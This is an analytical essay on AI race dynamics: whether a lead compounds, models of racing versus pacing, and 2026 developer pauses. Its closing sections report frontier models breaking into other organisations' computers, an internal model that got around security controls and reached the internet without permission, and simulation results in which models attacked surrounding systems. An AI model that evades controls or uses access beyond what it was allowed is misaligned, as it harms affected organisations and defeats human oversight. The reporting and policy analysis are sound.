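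In his illustration, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A group of countries that starts with 60 percent of world output therefore has 86 percent by the time the group's economy has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. A lead that stays fixed in years has much the same effect if growth speeds up. A country with an economy 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If both later double their output every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

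Davidson thinks the leader would have to meet several conditions, including producing more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25 percent, and roughly 50 percent together with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. Davidson suggests that the United States could reach about 70 percent by itself if AI did for it what industrialisation did for Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. But that rise took four centuries, and a country that already produces a quarter of world output has much less room to multiply its share.

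A leader that cut off trade would also temporarily lose income. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, so the leader would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. A leader with more than half of the world's output would then keep its share, and could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year.

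The hardest condition to meet is stopping technology from spreading. AI can design a robot, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems might direct German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of the most profitable sales its companies could make. Davidson thinks the most likely route to such a ban is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power could also impose one.

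He adds that a temporary lead could become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a briefly dominant country might claim most of the rest before others could reach it.

A single company would find this much harder. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of machinery and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake everyone else in time, the company's machinery would have to double every month. He estimates that machinery could double about once a year when AI first becomes able to do all human work, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided it would be fairer to start the nine months after AI systems had finished rapidly improving their own software, when they might design machinery that grows much faster. This makes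 the company's success more plausible, but he still considers it unlikely.

### Spying when AI systems do the research

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how much technology would spread. As in his 2019 essay, he argued that people would copy no faster than before while the leader's research sped up. He also expected spying to become harder, because when AI systems do the research, hardly anyone knows the important secrets and a foreign government has few people to recruit. A country with better AI should also be better at keeping hackers out.

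Davidson answered that spying probably accounts for only a small part of the spread of technology, compared with selling and publishing. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier also has AI help and can examine a finished product. This argument holds only if the copier's AI is about as good as the inventor's, which Kokotajlo doubts. Davidson conceded that in a very fast intelligence explosion, being six months behind might be like facing a rival with a thousand times as many researchers, who are cleverer and think four times as fast.

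Their remaining disagreement is mostly about factories. Davidson expects rapid software improvement to end eventually, and the follower would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had many years of expansion ahead, the follower could catch up. Kokotajlo expects factories to start multiplying while the software is still improving, so the leader might own more than half of the world's useful machinery before the follower's AI was ready. The leader might also sabotage its rivals in the meantime.

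In Sytsma's terms, they disagree about whether λx would be positive and for how long. Kokotajlo's point about spies is persuasive for the research itself, but a company that wants income has to sell products, which customers can study.

### Whether AI research has begun to reinforce itself

The best available estimate suggests that AI research is not yet self-reinforcing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Better algorithms usually make the next discovery harder, but they also produce more capable AI, which can help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. If the two effects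 add up to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself, and if they add up to less, it slows down unless people keep adding resources.

This threshold is closely related to λx. If two rivals have equal staff and computing power and never copy each other, then above the threshold the one with the better algorithms also improves at a faster percentage rate, so the gap widens, while below it the gap narrows. Copying would tend to narrow the gap in both cases, so λx can be negative even when research is self-reinforcing.

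Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would cross the threshold if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the present figure at about 9 percent, which suggests that λx is negative today, though they see signs that the figure has been rising. But in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

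AI companies' own figures show that AI is doing much more of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude models were writing 80 percent of the company's code by 2026, up from less than 5 percent before it previewed its coding agent. Code output per person had risen eightfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced on Willison's software blog (2026).

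None of these figures measures how much faster the research itself goes. If coding were 40 percent of a researcher's work and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only about one and a half times as fast, because the other 60 percent would take as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be less valuable than what people wrote when code took longer to write. The spending figures measure how much AI the researchers used, but not how much they gained from it.

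METR tried to measure the results more directly using a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent speedup. METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. AI agents had so far made only small contributions. The result may be out of date because developers have since released stronger models.

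Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but at present takes only the low-hanging fruit. The agent could produce a burst of improvements when a company first uses it, then very few until a better agent can make the harder ones. A company that measured only the burst would overestimate how much its AI was speeding up the research.

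### Why faster progress need not widen the gap

Rapid progress is poor evidence that AI progress is reinforcing itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows this with a model similar to those used for epidemics. AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of equal size, just as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev's reproduction number is χa/σ, where *a* is how much better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A company that spends heavily can progress quickly even if its number is below 1. A company whose number has just passed 1 may show no visible change at first, because each round of improvement requires developing a new system.

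Burtsev also shows that several companies can accelerate one another's progress even if no company's progress would accelerate alone. Suppose that two equal companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and that each also gains 0.4 from every improvement the other makes. If both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, so both accelerate. If one is a unit above their common trend and the other a unit below, the first keeps only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 of its advantage in the next round, so the gap shrinks. An intelligence explosion could therefore occur while rivals stay level.

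In this two-company case, the lead compounds only if a company's own number exceeds what it passes to its rival by more than 1. If the leader's own number is 1.2, its lead shrinks when it passes on 0.4 and grows when it passes on 0.1. Secrecy would therefore matter most just as research became self-reinforcing, which is also when Kokotajlo expects spying to become hardest.

Self-reinforcement may not last, either. Burtsev shows that the reproduction number can fall below 1 again as the remaining discoveries become harder to make, until a new scientific idea makes more discoveries possible. Sytsma keeps λx constant for 20 years. If a feedback of 0.5 lasted only two years, a leader that began 28 percent ahead would reach about twice the follower's income. If the feedback then fell to −0.14, the leader would be only 40 percent ahead five years later. If the feedback instead stayed at 0.5 for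 five years, the leader would have 21 times the follower's income, and the follower would need decades to recover.

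## When a leader can afford to slow down

A leader that slows down to make its AI safer may lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

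Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To beat it, the second team has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of less than *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It has no reason to compete if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can safely choose any level up to

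*s* = Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.3, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. It can be more careful if it is further ahead or if losing matters less to its rival.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
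| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make this race more dangerous, partly because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. The danger also depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ falls from 2 to 1, the risk for two teams that know nothing about capability rises from zero to 50 percent, because a small cut in safety is more likely to decide the race.

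Information also increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak can win only by gambling, and a leader that knows its rival is close can take few precautions if it wants to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether it is higher when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's depends on enmity and μ. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

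The teams in the model choose once and can't react to each other afterwards. The model shows why a team with a lead can be cautious, but not how many months it can slow down.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Gan works out the number of months for a leader that stops completely. The follower gains a fixed amount *a* each month from its own research. Through diffusion it also closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap *G* remains. Once the leader stops, the gap changes each month by

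−(*a* + δ*G*)

If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader stops, it will be this size after *t* months:

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) equals 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. Gan writes *u* for δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Catch-up time is then

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

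To compare this with the calendar lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped. It was gaining *a* + δ*G*₀ per month, so its lag was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months, or *u*/(δ(1 + *u*)). With a lag of six months and a *u* of 3.9, δ is 3.9/(6 × 4.9), or about 0.133. The follower therefore closes about 13 percent of the gap each month by copying, and catches up in ln(4.9)/0.133 months, or about 12 months.

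The extra six months arise because the follower runs out of things to copy. It gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion when the leader stops, so it finishes at only a fifth of its original speed. The more it relied on copying, the longer it takes:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | *u* | Catch-up time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 months |
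| 58 percent | 1.4 | 9 months |
| 80 percent | 3.9 | 12 months |
| 94 percent | 15.8 | 18 months |

Nobody has measured *u*. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lag and the catch-up time, so the formula shows only how much copying those two estimates imply. The result depends heavily on the lag. If catch-up still takes a year, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress when the lag is four months, but only 58 percent when it is eight.

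Gan's fuller model lets research speed up as AI improves and computing power grows, but he chose its parameters so that catch-up time is again 12 months. He uses it to test ways of lengthening the leader's pause. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting its chips, raises catch-up time to 13.5 months. Using better security to halve the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9. Neither gives the leader many extra months, and the model leaves out what such measures would cost and whether they would work.

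### How slowly a leader can go

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it gains ν a month, the gap tends towards (ν − *a*)/δ. This limit is positive, and the leader never loses first place, as long as ν is greater than *a*, the follower's monthly gain from its own research. A slower leader eventually loses first place unless it reaches its goal before then.

In the 30-point example from the start, the leader and the follower have each been gaining five points a month. The follower makes one of its five points itself and copies the other four. The leader now chooses a new speed.

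| Leader's new speed, in points a month | What happens to its 30-point lead | How long it could later stop without losing the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | stays at 30 | 12 months |
| 2 | shrinks towards 7.5 | about 5 months |
| 1 | shrinks towards zero | almost no time |
| 0.5 | gone after about 16 months | – |
| 0 | gone after about 12 months | – |

At two points a month, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely, even though it has cut its speed by more than half. But if it later discovers a serious danger and wants to stop, it has about five months instead of twelve.

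In his fuller model, Gan expresses the minimum speed as a share of computing power. The leader normally uses half its computing power to make its AI more capable. At the same level of capability, the follower's research runs at 13.1 percent of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so the leader can match the follower with 0.131², or 1.7 percent, of its usual research computing, which is about 0.86 percent of all its computing power. If it uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

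This minimum looks too low for the United States and China. China has roughly a sixteenth of the United States' computing power. Under the square-root rule, an equally skilled follower with that share would do research at a quarter of the leader's speed, almost twice as fast as Gan assumes. The leader would then need to use about 3 percent of its computing power to stay ahead. It could still slow down a great deal, but much less than Gan's figure implies.

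### What the time is worth

In Gan's example, the danger is greatest from when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers until it surpasses human scientists in every field. He calls this the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Following the AI Futures Project, he assumes that a leader developing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI. If a follower is racing too, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader spends its 12 spare months on safety research, that chance falls to 29 percent.

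Most of this benefit also depends on the assumption that the follower's AI stops being dangerous once the leader finishes. Gan suggests that the leader might carry out some kind of defensive intervention. If the follower's development remains dangerous until the follower also finishes, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 percent to 94 percent. A leader able to make a rival's AI harmless might have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. So in this model, a pause by one side helps most if its lead eventually gives it a great deal of power over the other.

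It also matters when the leader slows down. Three-quarters of the leader's danger at full speed falls in the second half of its capability gains, which takes only about three months. A domestic rule that limits the leader's risk in any one month would slow it mostly in this last stretch, giving the follower time to draw close just as AI becomes most dangerous. In Gan's simulation, such a rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent. If the leader instead devotes a steady 5 percent of its computing power to capability and 25 percent to safety throughout, the chance falls to 41 percent. These percentages describe an invented scenario, but the advice to use spare time early holds wherever danger grows with capability and the follower keeps racing.

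### When both rivals would slow down

So far, the follower has raced no matter what the leader did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two rival firms would both slow down out of self-interest. Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed whenever it likes. Safety research and society's preparations advance at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, but it can then come at any moment, and it ends both firms' profits for good.

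A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed and shrinks at β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. *Pacing* means moving at exactly speed *g*, in step with safety.

In the simplest version, the disaster rate (or hazard) is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of *r*, each firm's future profits are worth

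1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but each year brings a risk of losing everything. The value is then

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

When both firms slow down, each loses (1 − *g*)α of growth because its own AI improves more slowly, but regains (1 − *g*)β because its rival's AI does too. A firm that slows down alone regains nothing. A leader whose rival will race no matter what therefore slows down only if the hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)α, a higher threshold than when both slow down.

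These two thresholds divide the possibilities into three regions. The example column assumes that α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Under these assumptions, a year of racing would raise a firm's profits by about half if its rival stood still.

| Hazard | In the example | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 10 percent a year | only racing |
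| Between the two thresholds | 10 to 20 percent a year | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 20 percent a year | only pacing |

In the middle region, racing and pacing are both equilibria, patterns that can last because neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. With a hazard of 15 percent a year and a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit to each firm and racing only 5 times, so both would prefer that both pace. But a leader that expects its rival to race would, by pacing, give up 20 percent a year in growth to avoid a 15 percent hazard, so it races too, even if both firms fully understand the danger.

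Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can avoid a race if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever speeds up. When the hazard never exceeds the upper threshold, this arrangement can hold if and only if each firm always prefers joint pacing to joint racing. It becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while.

Pacing in this model leads to parity. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader waits or advances only as fast as safety does. After that, the two advance side by side. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the race to end once they are level. It does so only if AI isn't already too far ahead of safety. If it is, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader does better to keep racing. Two firms that would have paced early on may therefore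 both be unwilling to do so later.

A higher hazard, faster progress in safety, and more patient firms all favour pacing. In the example, if safety advances at 80 percent of top speed instead of half, the thresholds fall from 10 and 20 percent to 4 and 8 percent, because firms lose less by keeping to the pace of safety. But faster safety research can't always end a race. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance between AI and safety, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain self-sustaining however close the pace of safety comes to the firms' top speed. Patience matters only when the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later.

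The thresholds would be lower if the firms cared about more than their profits. A disaster here costs a firm only its own future income, so it accepts risks that the public might find outrageous.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

A leading country usually contains several competing companies. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper that uses the same model of AI progress, examines three such companies and leaves out foreign rivals. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If none occurs, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

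When the companies race, each devotes half its computing power to capability, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they instead follow a common rule that maximises their combined value, each devotes 0.06 percent to capability, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

The figures for the race are inputs. Gan again took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the companies chose to spend half their computing power. The finding is how much more slowly the same companies would go if they decided together. If the group can delay by no more than a year, the common rule gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

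The difference comes from how each company weighs a month's delay. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period. As a group, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered this hazard by 0.0025, just enough to offset the delay in their profits. A racing company wants a reduction of 0.0825, 33 times as much. Of the increase, 0.005 arises because the company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and the other 0.075 comes from the chance to take the prize from the others.

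One company can't do much about this alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

A common rule within one country may still set too slow a pace if a foreign rival is racing. In his model of two countries, Gan finds that a leader spending only 0.06 percent on capability would lose its lead after about 14 months, long before the 69 months were up. With safety research at its usual level, the best steady share to spend on capability is 2.5 percent. Gan's formula then gives a takeoff period of about 38 months, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is still 57 percent, and more than half of that comes from the foreign rival. In this example, domestic rules can therefore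 give a country's companies roughly two extra years, and an international agreement would have to provide the rest.

### Do rivals agree about the danger?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If we drop that assumption, the less worried firm decides the outcome. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one firm believes the hazard is 15 percent a year and the other believes it is 5 percent. The second firm expects racing to be worth 10 times its current profit and pacing only 6.7 times, so it races. The first firm then races too, because 15 percent is too low for it to slow down alone. Evidence that convinces the less worried firm that the hazard is higher may therefore do more to encourage restraint than a promise of restraint from the more worried firm.

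Gan's results also depend on how dangerous he assumes AI is. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race from 75 percent to 25, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, so companies acting separately still go faster than they would together. But the prize explains less of the difference. Below about 12 percent, the model can't explain why companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability. Gan reports that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. The researchers weren't asked about a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than the average future, so their answers don't rule out his figures. But they do show that many informed people start from a much lower estimate.

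Firms that agree about the danger may still distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each think the other might be reckless and never stop. In this earlier model, only further development is dangerous, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm would like to stop immediately if the other does too. If they trust each other too little, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, two sensible firms rarely race forever. Improving trust therefore has the largest effect when it moves the firms out of the lowest range.

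### How valuable is winning?

The clearest result the models share is that people race harder when they think more depends on winning. With five teams that know everyone's capability and a μ of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster if losing is as bad as a disaster, but about 45 percent if it is half as bad. In Gan's model, the takeoff period grows from 18 months to 29 when finishing early is half as important for winning the prize, and shrinks to less than 15 months when it is twice as important.

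Leaders may therefore race because they wrongly believe that a short lead will decide everything. A government that doubts whether a few months' lead could disarm a nuclear rival has less reason to fear coming second. Companies, however, compete for customers and investors, so a few months' lead can matter a great deal to them even if it never gives anyone power over a foreign state.

Pacing depends on the threat that a rival will respond if a firm speeds up. The race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finish line, so a firm that speeds up always faces that response. If a lead were decisive, the threat could fail, because the leader could win before its rival responded. Pacing is easiest to sustain when no firm is close to a decisive advantage, which is another reason for a leader to slow down early.

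### More than two players

Extra competitors usually make restraint harder. In Gan's model of competing companies, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months with two companies, 18 with three and less than 15 with four or five. However, more competitors needn't ruin cooperation if they can all see what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, two trusting firms that observe each other perfectly both stop by a certain point. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still developing would prefer to stop, the firm before it knows this, and so on back to the first.

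How much time a leader has also depends on who its nearest rival is. An American company that stops alone is likely to lose first place to another American company within weeks. If the whole American industry stops, the nearest rival is abroad, and the available time may be close to a year. A company can therefore be right that it would lose its lead by slowing down, even when the country as a whole could slow down and stay ahead.

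### Mistakes about the race

A leader that misjudges its position can pause for too long. Suppose it believes that its rival is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress by copying. By Gan's formula, the leader has 12 months before the rival catches up, so it decides to pause for ten. If the rival is actually four months behind and gets 58 percent of its progress by copying, it catches up after six months. General Groves's error about the Soviet bomb was far larger. A prudent leader would plan a pause much shorter than its best estimate of the catch-up time and keep checking how fast the rival was progressing.

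Better information seems to worsen outcomes in Armstrong and colleagues' model but improve them in Fudenberg and Koh's, because the models differ in what teams can do with it. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and then choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continually and can respond to what they see. A leader considering a slowdown is usually in a position like that of Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so it should want to see what its rival is doing.

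A company might still mistake a rival's release of an older, finished AI model for a sign that the rival has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's arrangement, any departure from the agreed pace sets off a permanent race, which does no harm in their theoretical model because nobody in it ever makes this mistake. Real companies would need a milder response, such as racing for a few months and then offering to slow down again. An error would then do less damage, but a rival would also have less reason to keep to the agreement.

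## What AI developers and governments did about restraint in 2026

Models of pacing can show when a leader has a large enough lead to slow down, but not whether a real developer would do so. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work on their most capable AI models while rivals were close behind. The pauses of known length lasted from two weeks to at least six, and other work continued during all of them.

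### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It now commits to delay in only two situations.

Anthropic will delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

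Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when race models predict the most danger. Anthropic gives no figure for a significant lead, and it may seldom have one, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic used up a lead on safety work, the commitment would lapse as the rival caught up.

A model counts as highly capable once it can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has since revised the test, and under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, a model doesn't qualify if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. The commitment to delay therefore takes effect only around the start of an intelligence explosion.

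Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Gan found that one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which supports the argument. Since April, Anthropic has also said that it may pause in other circumstances, though it doesn't promise to.

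In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the researchers Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far. Some people had relied on the old promise. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing it as binding more than a dozen times. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. That goes too far, because a public promise still makes a change of course embarrassing. But a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on a promise that the other company can rewrite by itself.

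### The pauses of August and September

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research computing clusters. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be "Critical" in hacking. OpenAI uses this label for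 a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Other small training runs and tests had continued throughout. Work on products for customers had also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

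OpenAI described the cost as great, and its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The investigation was probably cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that its computing cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the same amount would pay for one to three days of their use.

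OpenAI had also told the White House that it would delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously slowed one of its own models over hacking concerns. The delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), six days after restarting the large run. That run was for later versions of Astra, so the longest part of the pause delayed those versions, not Astra itself.

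Anthropic slowed down in the same period. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. At the end of August, its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

OpenAI's new precautions soon proved inadequate. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

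OpenAI didn't trust the successor to GPT-6 Astra enough to release it, which was surprising because Astra had done well in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. If safety results carry over this poorly from one model to the next, a leader may need spare time for every new model rather than a single long pause.

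### Releasing a model without all its abilities

OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers and planned to offer them first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

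Restricting access to a model protects the public, but it doesn't slow the leading company's research, since it can still use the full model internally. It may even lengthen the company's lead, because rivals can't train their own models on the restricted model's answers.

### Calls for a common pace

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that investing in safety was no longer enough. He wanted capabilities to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, though he expected progress would still seem fast. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his three proposals: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together,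 and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

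Such statements could matter if rivals are in the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. But supporting pacing in general doesn't commit a company to any particular speed. Zuckerberg is only one of the five, but his reluctance matters because a single well-funded company that keeps racing can give the others a reason to race too.

### What governments agreed to

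President Trump did not want a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he had promised not to hold the technology back. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

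- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan uses his model of three competing companies to estimate what more safety research could achieve without such a limit. If every company raises its safety research from 5 percent of its computing power to 25 percent, each also raises its capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, because moving fast has become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

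The model probably exaggerates how much the companies would speed up. It leaves out the income that customers bring, so in this case the companies use all their computing power for research and none for customers. Some speedup is still plausible, since a company that feels safer may give up some of the added safety to move faster.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that even these meetings may raise concerns under competition law. An agreement to slow development could raise more serious concerns, so companies that want a common pace may need government permission as well as trust in each other.

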